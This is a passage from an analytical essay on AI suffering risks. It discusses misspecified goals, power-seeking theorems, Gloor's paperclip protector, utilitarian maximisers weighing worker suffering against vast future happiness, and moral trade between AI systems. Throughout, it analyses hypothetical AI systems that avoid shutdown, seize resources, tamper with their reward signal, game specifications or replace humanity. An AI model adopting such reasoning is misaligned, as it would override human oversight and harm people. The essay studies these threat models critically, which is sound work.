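The robot starts at the top of the table and works down. At first this benefits the person, because output was scarce and welfare plentiful. Anyone who judged the robot at the second row would call it a success. After that, the person loses more than they gain from each step, but the robot's goal gives it no reason to stop.

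Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example about a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the system's goal. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. It ends up lower than it began whichever two attributes the goal includes.

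By the main theorem, optimising the incomplete goal eventually takes total value below any given level, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough for that level. In the table, a floor of −100 is enough to take total value below −1,000. The theorem assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is usually the case when returns diminish.

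The result depends on competition between the goods. If healthier workers produced more, the robot would look after their health to raise output, but only until improving it further would reduce output. The result also depends on the goal staying fixed. The paper shows that people can do better if they can revise the goal as the world changes, or if the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes unchanged.

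Milder versions of the problem already occur. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes a healthcare screening system from 2019 that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because of unequal access, less money was spent on Black patients' care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It harmed them without any ill will because its goal measured spending and left out need.

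Putting too much into a goal can be as damaging as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system with a terminal goal, which people want for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching the terminal one. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the terminal goal earns 1,000 points but then leaves the system waiting for about 1,000 steps, an average of roughly one point per step. If the designer mistakenly awards 50 points per step for staying at the instrumental goal, the system earns the most by staying there forever. If the instrumental goal were running experiments on minds that can suffer, the system would keep running them long after they had stopped being useful.

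### An empty world or a miserable one

When the uncounted good in the table reaches zero, the person has lost a great deal, but nobody is necessarily suffering. For example, an AI that covered the Earth with factories run by unfeeling machines would leave a world that had lost value, with no art or friendship and nobody who could suffer from their absence. The last three rows contain disvalue, which is worse than nothing, because minds exist there and their lives are bad.

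Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, because zero has no special meaning in their model. The paper does not discuss suffering, but the condition about floors is relevant to the difference. Many things people value have a floor at zero. The most an indifferent system can do to a forest, for example, is remove it. Welfare, however, can fall far below zero, and with enough minds the total can be astronomically negative.

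The table also assumes that lowering welfare from 0 to −25 frees 25 units for the factory. In the model, lowering an attribute always frees resources, however low it already is. That is believable for a forest, where every tree felled makes room for something else, but for welfare it is believable only up to a point. A factory owner can save money by cutting rest and safety, but deliberately tormenting the workers would take time and equipment. And if the factory has no workers who can suffer, there is no welfare to cut. The system would have to create such workers and supply them with energy, and it would do so only if they were useful.

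A powerful system will sacrifice an omitted value if that value competes with its goal, more of the goal is always better, and nobody can correct the system. Mass suffering would result only if minds that can suffer were also useful to the system and preventing their suffering took more resources than allowing it. The theorem supports the prediction of sacrifice but not the prediction of mass suffering, which rests on much less certain claims about workers and simulations.

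### Why so many goals call for resources

The robot in the model starts with a budget, but a real system would have to acquire one. The standard reason to expect it to do so is that resources help with almost any goal. This is part of a wider idea called instrumental convergence, developed by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which also covers staying in operation, keeping one's goal and gathering information.

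Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simplified version of their example, an agent in a hallway can go left into a room with one place where it can stay for good, go right into a room with two such places, or shut down permanently. Each of these four final states has a reward, which the agent collects for as long as it stays in that state.

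Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in an unknown order. Of the 24 possible orders, shutdown has the highest reward in 6, the left-hand room in 6 and the right-hand room in 12. An agent that maximizes only its long-run reward therefore goes right in half of the cases and shuts down in a quarter of them. It avoids shutdown in the other three quarters only because the highest reward is elsewhere.

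Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from that state onward, across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A position in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With nine places to choose from, the power would be 9/10.

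Their theorems extend the counting to every possible way of shuffling any set of rewards among the states. If one choice leads to the same options as another, apart from relabelling, plus some extra ones, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens one of these results. In a toy world of this kind, avoiding shutdown maximises average reward in at least three-quarters of the shuffles. In the video game Pac-Man, the paper suggests, perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying at once the best choice.

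The theorems do not prove that a goal-directed system would take over. They apply to optimal behaviour in worlds with finitely many states, while real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe the whole state of the world. Counting all the shuffles equally is a way to express ignorance about the goal, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose goals at random. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

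Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even the conjecture would not be enough. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

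He also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland has more options than either room, so by the same theorems most shuffles would send the agent there for good. If so, designers could easily fix the danger by adding a Dreamland. But if the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

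The Dreamland objection seriously weakens the case for using these theorems as forecasts. It does less to weaken the informal argument about resources, which doesn't depend on counting states, since a paperclip maximiser needs metal whether shutdown is described as one state or a million. In the bank example, Thorstad's other values restrain him, but a paperclip maximiser by definition has no other values. His objection therefore bears much more on how likely anyone is to build such a system than on what it would do.

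In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes and proves that, on several definitions of power, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to prefer the more powerful position. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of positions by power.

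Which kind of influence counts as more powerful depends on what the agent wants. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might choose between ruling out one, which leaves the other three equally likely, and raising one to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with three of the four outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, because this raises its chance of being satisfied from 5/6 under the other option to certainty. An agent that is content with only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, because this gives it a 1/2 chance of being satisfied instead of 1/3.

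The ambiguity mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost anything with near-certainty. Tarsney argues that most goals would make such power tempting, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the attempt would severely set back its goals. Gaining power need not take it from others. If each person in a group of friends would accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, everyone has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as with a system that wants the forest's land for factories.

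### The paperclip protector

Gloor argues that a modest goal could lead to more by-product suffering than a boundless one, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. He compares the paperclip maximiser with a "paperclip protector", which only wants to keep one existing paperclip safe. The maximiser could have made more paperclips with the resources it uses for research, simulations and defence. The protector already has its paperclip, so it can devote a galaxy to simulating possible threats without losing anything it cares about.

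A toy calculation makes the argument more definite. Suppose that both systems have 100 units of resources, and that spending I units on protective computing gives a chance of I / (I + 1) of surviving every threat. The maximiser turns the remaining units into paperclips, so it chooses I to maximise

(100 − I) × I / (I + 1),

which gives I = √101 − 1, or about 9. The protector wants only the highest chance of survival and spends all 100. Its last unit raises that chance by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but it has nothing better to do with the unit. It ends up with about eleven times as much protective computing as the maximiser, and if such computing contains suffering, perhaps eleven times as much suffering.

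The result depends on the assumption that extra computing doesn't harm the system itself. More machines might also mean more accidents, more rebellions and more attention from rivals. If every unit in use, whatever its purpose, subtracts one percentage point from the chance of survival, the protector does best with 9 units and leaves the other 91 unused. The maximiser also uses 9 for protection, plus about 40 for paperclips, so the difference that Gloor describes disappears.

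A protector could also settle for a fixed level of safety. If it were satisfied with a 95% chance of survival, it would stop at 19 units in the first version of the calculation. The unlimited demand for resources comes from wanting to be as certain as possible, which can give a system with almost any modest goal a reason to gather more.

Gloor's argument also assumes that research and strategy involve more suffering than making paperclips does. Tomasik's invented estimates likewise attribute far more suffering to experiments than to robot workers. If factory work involved much suffering, the maximiser's factories could cause more suffering than the protector's simulations.

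In another respect, low opportunity costs make the protector less alarming. Suppose painless computing takes twice the resources of the painful kind. In the first version of the calculation, switching to it reduces the protector's chance of survival from about 99% to 98%. The maximiser loses about 8% of the paperclips it expects to make. A system indifferent to suffering would accept neither loss, but a very slight concern for suffering, or a little compensation from someone concerned about it, could persuade the protector to switch. Gloor notes that protectors may be easier to compromise with, but that they might also use this flexibility to serve maximisers in exchange for benefits.

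The comparison matters in practice because some plausible failures resemble the protector. A system trained by reinforcement learning might come to care only about its own reward signal and take control of it. Once the signal is at its maximum, the system only has to keep it there. Gloor, following Bostrom, expects that a clever system of this kind would first plan a takeover and then settle other galaxies for protection and research. He concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should give special attention to safety in reinforcement learning. This conclusion is reasonable only if such a system would keep putting resources into protection for very small gains, and the calculation shows that this assumption is fragile.

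### Would there be a single, consistent maximiser?

Both of Gloor's systems pursue one goal with perfect consistency, and it is doubtful that advanced AI would do the same. A common argument that it would uses the example of an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The agent would pay a penny for each swap to a drink it prefers, and after three swaps it would have its original drink and three pence less. According to the argument, training penalises such losses, so a highly trained system should come to act as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score.

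Tarsney, whose own proofs assume agents of this type, is sceptical of the argument. The argument does count against circular preferences. But a system with no settled preference between some options can still avoid a sure loss, for instance by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already given up. Consistency also doesn't limit what a system wants, so a perfectly consistent system might want to make a single cup of tea and then switch itself off.

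Less consistent systems would not necessarily be safe, however. Companies and governments are not coherent maximisers, yet they have sustained factory farming for decades. Causing large-scale suffering requires only enough consistency to keep a profitable project going, which is much less than the theorems require. Inconsistency does weaken the prediction that a system would push an omitted value to its minimum.

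Thorstad doubts that designers must write a machine's goal as a crude formula, an assumption behind stories in which a machine told to cure cancer gives everyone tumours for research. Language models understand a good deal of ordinary morality. When he asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

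One conversation is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Hadshar discusses language models that had expressed a willingness to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. She argues that expressing a willingness is different from acting on it, and that the models may only be imitating their training data. By the same reasoning, a model's refusal to give people tumours could be imitation.

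In her 2023 review, she judged the evidence for dangerous power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". She found many cases of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but not as intended. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because it scored more points that way than by finishing. In one study she reviewed, more capable agents given faulty goals strayed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly. She considered the theoretical case for power-seeking fairly strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no public examples in AI systems at the time. The six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk, so her sample included no sceptics.

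Writers also disagree about whether any one system would gain control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews this dispute as it applies to rival states. Some writers believe that the first to build superintelligence could dominate the world, since AI could speed up its own improvement and copy itself in huge numbers. Others reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, that opponents would find countermeasures, and that spies would soon erase any lead. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the usefulness of power predicts much less about an agent's behaviour in a world with many powerful agents, because seeking power there is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives.

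Having many agents does not by itself protect a value that they all leave out. If ten systems each control a tenth of the resources in the factory example and none includes welfare in its goal, each can reduce welfare to its minimum in its own territory. If one of them does include it, welfare may survive in that system's territory, provided the system can defend its share. That system could help the minds in the other nine territories only if it could offer their owners something in return or make them stop.

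## Could a system that wants happiness still cause mass suffering?

Including everyone's welfare in a system's goal may not prevent mass suffering. Gloor counts a system that maximises happiness minus suffering, as classical utilitarianism recommends, among the dangerous ones. He accepts that it would prefer not to create suffering, other things being equal. But it would weigh its workers' misery against the happiness their work made possible. If the happy minds it plans to simulate are worth far more to it than the suffering involved in the build-up, the happiness lost by using a gentler method that is slower or needs more resources may outweigh the suffering prevented. In practice, he suggests, such a system could be about as reckless as a paperclip maximiser.

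A system may achieve less of its own goal if it chooses a gentler or slower method. Sotala and Gloor illustrate this with an estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. A utilitarian superintelligence that took this number literally might build its settlement robots with suffering subroutines if those were the easiest to make and a painless design would take longer to develop.

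### What a delay costs

Sotala and Gloor's figure of 10^14 lives lost per second comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from the observation that stars are burning their fuel with nobody there to use it. The text on his website gives two estimates. If computers powered by the stars of our local supercluster could simulate people, about 10^29 lives are lost per second. If each of the supercluster's 10^13 stars supported only ten billion biological humans, 10^23 people could live there at once, and over 10^13 lives are lost per second. Sotala and Gloor's figure is close to the second estimate, and the difference doesn't affect their argument.

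Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though numbers like these make any delay look unbearable. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

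If a delay of 10 million years loses at most 1% of the total, a delay of one year loses at most about a billionth, ignoring the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach in the meantime. A loss of 10^13 lives per second can be the same as a loss of one billionth of the total per year. A maximiser would compare that loss with the suffering it could prevent by waiting, which might also be astronomical.

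### When would it switch?

Neither of the two papers on suffering risks gives a rule for this comparison, but a simple one is easy to write down. Suppose the suffering caused by the fastest and cheapest method cancels a share s of the future's value. A gentler method would prevent all of that suffering, but it takes d years to develop and permanently reduces the happiness produced by a share c. The happiness maximiser switches to the gentler method only if

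s > d/10^9 + c.

Bostrom's population of 10^23 people, each living for a century, would add up to 10^30 lives over a billion years. The table uses that as the total at stake and shows how much suffering the system would tolerate for some invented delays and losses. The last column counts miserable lives, each as bad as a happy life is good.

| Delay | Permanent cost | Share of value that suffering could cancel | Equivalent in lives |
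|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | none | 0.000001% | 10^22 |
| 1,000 years | none | 0.0001% | 10^24 |
| none | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10^27 |
| none | 15% | 15% | 1.5 × 10^29 |

To avoid a ten-year delay, the system would tolerate suffering equal in weight to 10^22 lives, more than a trillion for every person now alive. Or suppose the gentler method causes no delay but reduces happiness by 0.1%, while the suffering from the painful method cancels 0.05% of the value. The system would keep the painful method, leaving suffering equal in weight to 5 × 10^26 lives. By its own standard, this future is 99.95% as good as one without the suffering. With Bostrom's estimate for simulated people, every number in the last column would be 10^15 times as large.

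The rows about delay are less worrying than they look. A system that wanted to avoid delay could start with the robots it had and replace them once it developed better ones. Nothing slower than light can get beyond the nearest dozen or so stars in ten years, and a radio message carrying new software would overtake probes already on their way. These updates would confine most of the suffering to the first few settlements, unless it depended on hardware that was hard to replace.

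A utilitarian system that followed Bostrom's advice would also have other reasons to wait. By his estimate, a thousand-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points. The system could design workers that feel no pain during the same pause, without extending it.

If a rival might seize control during those ten years, adding one percentage point to the risk of losing everything, the expected loss from waiting would be a million times the loss from the delay alone. The system would then tolerate suffering equal in weight to 10^28 lives to avoid waiting. Sotala and Gloor's example of robots built in haste is therefore more believable for a system in a race than for a secure singleton.

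A permanent loss of happiness is harder to avoid, because waiting doesn't reduce it. In a footnote, Gloor considers an AI that values happiness but also cooperates with people who want to reduce suffering. He expects that it would still create some suffering, but that it might eliminate most of it by using algorithms less prone to suffering and by running fewer or coarser simulations. He guesses that this need not reduce the happiness produced by more than, say, 15%.

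Gloor doesn't derive the 15%, and he offers it as an example of a loss that isn't very large. It would be too large for an uncooperative system to accept. If the suffering cancels 0.05% of the value, giving up 15% to prevent it would lose the system 300 times as much as it gained. The estimate is encouraging only if something, such as a bargain with those who care more about suffering, gives the system a reason to accept that loss on their behalf.

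However, the choice need not be all or nothing, because gentler methods probably come in many degrees. The system would first adopt those that gave up the least happiness, and stop when the next one would give up more happiness than the suffering it removed. The comparison with a paperclip maximiser therefore goes too far, since a paperclip maximiser would not give up even a gram of metal to spare its workers. A happiness maximiser would have a reason to find out which of its parts can suffer, and even to make its workers enjoy their work, since their happiness would count too.

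### Happiness made to order

How much the suffering matters to such a system depends on how much happiness it could make with the same resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computing hardware that runs software designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. He calls this "hedonium", and its painful counterpart "dolorium". A utilitarian could then approximate the net pleasure in a settled galaxy as

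(energy used by hedonium × H) − (energy used by dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain dolorium yields per joule.

Shulman's default assumption is that H equals D. Life on Earth would then contribute a negligible amount to the total, and even advanced computers built for other tasks would matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. The total would be positive as long as there was moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and he thinks quite weak benevolence could bring that about. Sotala and Gloor treat this as an argument against expecting net suffering outcomes, in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones. They add that the possibility of optimised suffering makes astronomical suffering more likely, even if happiness outweighs it.

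A happiness maximiser would try to make only hedonium, so on these assumptions its future would be overwhelmingly good by utilitarian standards. Its workers would be worse off for it. Suppose the workforce uses a share w of all resources and contains p units of suffering per unit of resources, while hedonium produces h units of happiness from the same amount. A painless workforce would need a fraction g more resources. Switching prevents w × p of suffering and gives up w × g × h of happiness, so the system switches only if

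p / h > g.

If hedonium is a thousand times as intense as the workers' suffering, the system rejects any painless design that needs over 0.1% more resources, however large the workforce is. A company mildly concerned for its staff might readily accept that increase. The more efficiently the system can make happiness, the fewer resources it will give up to spare a worker from the same misery. If the workforce used 1% of all resources, its suffering would offset only about 0.001% of the total happiness, but it would still weigh as much as about 10^25 lives.

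The assumption that H equals D has met several objections. One is that, in ordinary life, severe pain seems stronger than any pleasure. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, on Reducing Suffering, observes that for most people no happy experience would be worth torture of the same length. Shulman explains this by evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one mating increases it, so the pain of the injury is stronger than the pleasure of the mating. An artificial mind need not inherit this difference.

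Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, suggested that pleasure might be harder to produce for a more basic reason, since far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman regarded this as another of the evolutionary arguments he had already set aside. Another commenter doubted that either substance would be common in a competitive future, because those who spent their resources on bliss would lose out to those who spent them on reproducing. That seems a fair objection to Shulman's forecast for the galaxy, but it hardly applies to a singleton, which has no competitors.

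Knutsson (2017) questions whether comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain means anything. Comparing the efficiency of fear and pride would require a unit of each, and he finds it just as unclear what a unit of pleasure or pain would be. One candidate is the smallest difference a subject can notice. But a machine could produce a huge number of barely noticeable differences, and some people might still not consider its suffering especially severe. He also points out that H and D measure totals, not intensity, so the worst pain could be much more intense than the best pleasure even if H and D were equal. Even if dolorium and hedonium were equally efficient to run, dolorium might take fewer resources to build.

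In a reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding doubts that the best pleasure and the worst suffering are equally intense. If people are mostly driven by needs that bother them, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, as some Epicureans held.

These disagreements would matter for a real system because its builders would have to give it an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, or a way to work one out. Different rates would give different values of p / h for the same workers. Two groups of builders could therefore agree on every fact about physics and brains, yet one group could build a system that spared its workers while the other built one that did not.

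### Other goals without a limit

Gloor's argument covers any goal for which more is always better, if that goal includes no regard for other value systems. Bostrom similarly argues that people who value human flourishing, meaningful relationships or aesthetic appreciation should also regret the potential lives lost through delay, provided they don't value one person's welfare less because others are happy too or because it comes later.

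These goals would treat suffering differently. A system that maximised the number of great paintings would give its workers' suffering no weight unless it affected the paintings, so it would be indifferent as well as uncooperative. A system that maximised flourishing would have some reason to avoid suffering, since, as Sotala and Gloor note, minds in enormous pain are probably not flourishing. But it could accept the pain for the sake of more flourishing elsewhere. Even a right not to suffer would offer little protection if the goal were to maximise the number of rights respected, because the system could violate one worker's right to protect the same right for two others.

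Some versions of utilitarianism would give a system more reason to hurry. Bostrom discusses a "person-affecting" version, which gives priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, people alive today must survive long enough to benefit from humanity settling space. Somewhat less than 1% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay would exclude nearly 1% of the present beneficiaries. Under the standard version, the same delay would lose only a billionth of the total value. A person-affecting system would therefore have a strong reason not to wait ten years for a painless design. Most of this urgency would disappear if the system could first stop people from ageing, which it might manage without leaving Earth.

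Diminishing returns could have the opposite effect. Suppose that a system devoting r per cent of the reachable resources to happiness achieves a value of 1 − 2^(−r/5). With all the resources it falls about one millionth short of the maximum, and with 85% of them about eight millionths short. Giving up 15% of the resources would lose only about seven millionths of the value, so even on Gloor's estimate the system would sacrifice very little. If the suffering cancelled 0.05% (500 millionths) of the value, the system would give up the resources needed to prevent it.

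This works only if suffering continues to count in full. If additional suffering also counted for less as the total grew, another galaxy of suffering would count for almost nothing after the first few settlements, and the system would behave much like an indifferent one.

### The people already here

Even on Bostrom's conservative estimate, a millisecond's delay in colonising space loses more potential lives than there are people alive today. A happiness maximiser would have some reason to keep these eight billion people alive and happy, but a stronger reason to replace them if it could make more happiness from the same matter.

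*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) examines this possibility. The argument is usually made against negative utilitarianism, the view that the only duty is to minimise suffering. That view seems to imply that anyone who could painlessly kill everybody should do so, and many philosophers have taken this as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to the argument.

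In a thought experiment called Suboptimal Earth, someone can slightly increase total future well-being by killing all sentient beings on Earth and replacing them with new ones, perhaps machines. Suboptimal Paradise is the same except that the existing world is a paradise with no suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that killing and replacing everyone would be right in both cases. If the only alternative is to leave everyone alone, negative utilitarianism rules out the replacement only when the new beings would suffer more than the existing ones would have.

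Knutsson considers an artificial general intelligence with something like utilitarian values. It might use up the resources people need to live, turn people into raw material or fuel, or kill them to stop them from interfering. But he thinks a careful and peaceful approach to building such an AI may well be best from a utilitarian perspective, because a failed attempt could lose vast amounts of happiness or even create vast suffering.

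Utilitarians have several replies. One is to accept the implication. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that wiser and happier beings will replace humanity and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may have in mind a gradual and peaceful change, though. Another reply is that killing everyone is very unlikely to have the best results in practice.

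A third reply is that a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out such killing, since people who calculate in every case tend to make things worse. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right under utilitarianism whenever it had the best results. The appeal to character also works better for people than for machines. People need firm habits partly because they are biased and easily tempted, and a system that could calculate consequences much more reliably would have less need for such habits.

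In a 2019 online discussion of these cases, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, Shulman agreed with Bostrom that it would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" not to leave existing beings even one galaxy out of billions. He added that convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to not denying them this. By giving up one galaxy in a billion, a utilitarian system would lose about as much value as it would from a one-year delay. A strict maximiser would still refuse to give it up without getting something in return, because a billionth of 10^30 lives is 10^21 lives. In the same discussion, Knutsson asked what would be best for a leader so powerful that everyone else's wishes hardly mattered tactically, which is also the situation of a singleton.

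Painless replacement would not itself be a suffering risk. But a system that would replace a paradise for a slight gain in happiness, against the wishes of everyone in it, is clearly uncooperative. Those people's objections would be no more likely to make it give up happiness that depended on suffering workers.

### Is it a failure at all?

A classical utilitarian can reply that a correct trade-off is not a failure. In the example with a permanent loss of 0.1%, sparing the workers would mean giving up 10^27 happy lives to prevent suffering that weighs half as much. The system counted every worker's pain in full, and it would have switched to the gentler method if that had meant giving up slightly less than half as many happy lives. The suffering looks monstrous mainly because the future is so large, and quoting 5 × 10^26 without the 10^30 happy lives is misleading. People already accept similar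 trade-offs when they build roads knowing that some people will die painfully on them, and when they have children knowing that some children will have terrible lives.

This is a good defence of the system's arithmetic, but it assumes that happiness and suffering count equally. If suffering counts k times as much as happiness, the gentler method is better whenever k × s is greater than c. In the same example, that is true for any k above 2. Someone who considered agony three times as important as an equal amount of happiness would not usually count as an extremist, but would still condemn what the system did. If c were 15% instead, k would have to exceed 300 for the gentler method to be better.

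The comparison with roads is also weaker than it looks, because most people who risk dying on a road also benefit from roads. A worker that suffers so that minds in another galaxy can be happy gets nothing in return. A utilitarian will answer that one being's happiness can make up for another's suffering, but many people reject utilitarianism for this reason.

A more radical answer is that some suffering is too great for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how to derive this from two premises that many people find plausible. The first is that however many happy lives we add to the world, also adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the world worse overall, even if those lives are only barely not worth living. The second is that some number of lives full of torture is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth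 living.

The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change which option is better. Given these assumptions, even one tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than some number k of mildly bad lives, then m tortured lives would be no worse than m × k mildly bad lives, which contradicts the second premise.

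Adding any number of happy lives to the world makes it worse overall if enough mildly bad lives are added with them. Replacing all those mildly bad lives with one tortured life is worse still. So adding the happy lives and the one tortured life is worse than adding nobody. If a single worker's life were bad enough, 10^30 happy lives could not make up for it.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion. We could reject it by holding that some lives are so good that they can justify any number of lives only just not worth living, or by denying that we can always compare two populations. But the second option still leaves a weaker conclusion, that happiness cannot outweigh some larger number of tortured lives, and a future with 10^30 inhabitants could easily contain more tortured lives than that.

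The main objection to the conclusion is that it seems to favour extinction, since somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life bad enough to count. Mogensen thinks this objection is weaker than the similar one against negative utilitarianism. The threshold could be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. A theory about which outcomes are better also doesn't tell us what we ought to do, and we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. Knutsson goes further and denies that positive well-being exists, so in his view the 10^30 happy lives contain nothing that could outweigh the suffering. He reports that he has never noticed an above-neutral experience of his own, but he accepts that others describe theirs differently and is unsure what more he could say to persuade them.

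Someone can object to the system without holding any of these views. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Some philosophers think that readers who sympathise with those who leave must believe that no happiness can outweigh such suffering. Mogensen suggests that these readers are instead responding to the wrongness of using an innocent person as a means. His own reaction is different when he imagines that the child's misery doesn't cause the city's happiness, but that people could help the child only by destroying that happiness.

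The suffering workers are much closer to the child in Le Guin's version, because the system creates them and uses their suffering to build its happy future. A person can refuse to use anyone this way even if using them would produce more happiness, but a pure happiness maximiser would refuse only if refusing increased total happiness.

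## Would a powerful system have reason to cooperate with other value systems?

A system that gives no weight to other people's values may still cooperate with them if doing so advances its own goals. Companies that care little about each other sign contracts because the other party has something to offer or could retaliate. A singleton, meaning a system so powerful that it has no rivals, would face nobody who could do either. It would need some other reason to cooperate, such as a promise it made before it gained control, a belief that distant agents make decisions the way it does, or a direct concern for what others want.

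### Trade between moral views

People usually trade because they want different things for themselves, but they can also trade because they want different things for the world. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul gives up meat and Victoria gives 1% of her income to charities that fight poverty, which neither would have done without the trade. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year donated to a cause he values by changing his diet.

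In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to control the first advanced AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems along with the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to remove the suffering even if most habitats have to go. Each group has a 50% chance of winning an outcome it values at 100, and the loser gets nothing, so the race is worth 50 to each. Tomasik then imagines a deal that removes 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each group values this deal at 60, both should prefer it to the race.

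Both sides can gain from a deal because their goals are not exact opposites. Tomasik thinks that groups opposed to suffering could make similar deals over suffering subroutines. They could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, and in return the other groups would use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. No group has to care about another's values for this to work. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space, but he would let others do it in return for safeguards, because he expects that those who want to reduce suffering have only a tiny chance of stopping them and a much better chance of getting part of what they want by agreement.

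### A bargain and its breaking point

Suppose systems A and B are competing for control of the future, and B wants only to minimise suffering. A's fast plan is worth 100 to A and causes 10 units of suffering. A gentler plan is worth 98 to A and causes none. B would build nothing if it were in charge, but it could allow A a suffering-free project worth 20 to A. The two could agree that A will use the gentler plan if A wins and B will allow the project if B wins.

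If A expects to win with probability p, competing without a deal is worth 100p to A. The deal is better for A only if

98p + 20(1 − p) > 100p,

which means that p must be below 10/11, or about 91%.

| A's chance of winning | Value to A without the deal | Value to A with the deal | Expected suffering the deal would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 27.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 59 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 90.2 | 9 |
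| 99% | 99 | 97.2 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 98 | 10 |

The deal would prevent the most suffering in the last two rows, but A has no reason to accept it there, because a system that is sure of winning gains nothing from B's promise.

If A would lose g units by following the gentle plan and B's offer is worth r units, A accepts when p is below r/(r + g). Gloor guesses that a happiness maximiser might lose 15% of its happiness by making the future much gentler. That makes g 15, so A accepts only when p is below about 57%. If g is 0.1, A accepts when p is below about 99.5%. A system that is nearly sure of winning may therefore still agree to measures that require very small sacrifices. At p = 95%, A would give up at most about 1.05 units. That is too little for the whole gentle plan, but if giving up half a unit were enough to remove half the suffering, A would agree to it.

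B could also offer more, by letting A carry out the whole gentle plan. The plan causes no suffering, so B would lose nothing by its own standard. The offer would be worth 98 to A whoever won, so A would accept it at any p below 98%. B might still stop at 20 if it doubted that a larger project would stay free of suffering. Even so, a value system whose only goal is the absence of something is unusually easy to cooperate with. Tomasik notes that negative utilitarians would want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but they have no plans to fill the universe with anything.

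### Signing before the result

The bargain works only if A agrees to it before knowing who has won, and keeps its word afterwards. Once A has won, the fast plan is worth two units more than the gentle one, and B can no longer punish a breach. B would foresee this and have no reason to reward A for a promise A wouldn't keep. Tomasik says such deals depend on robust mechanisms for making and maintaining them. Peaceful societies have courts and contracts, but AI development looks to him more like the "wild west".

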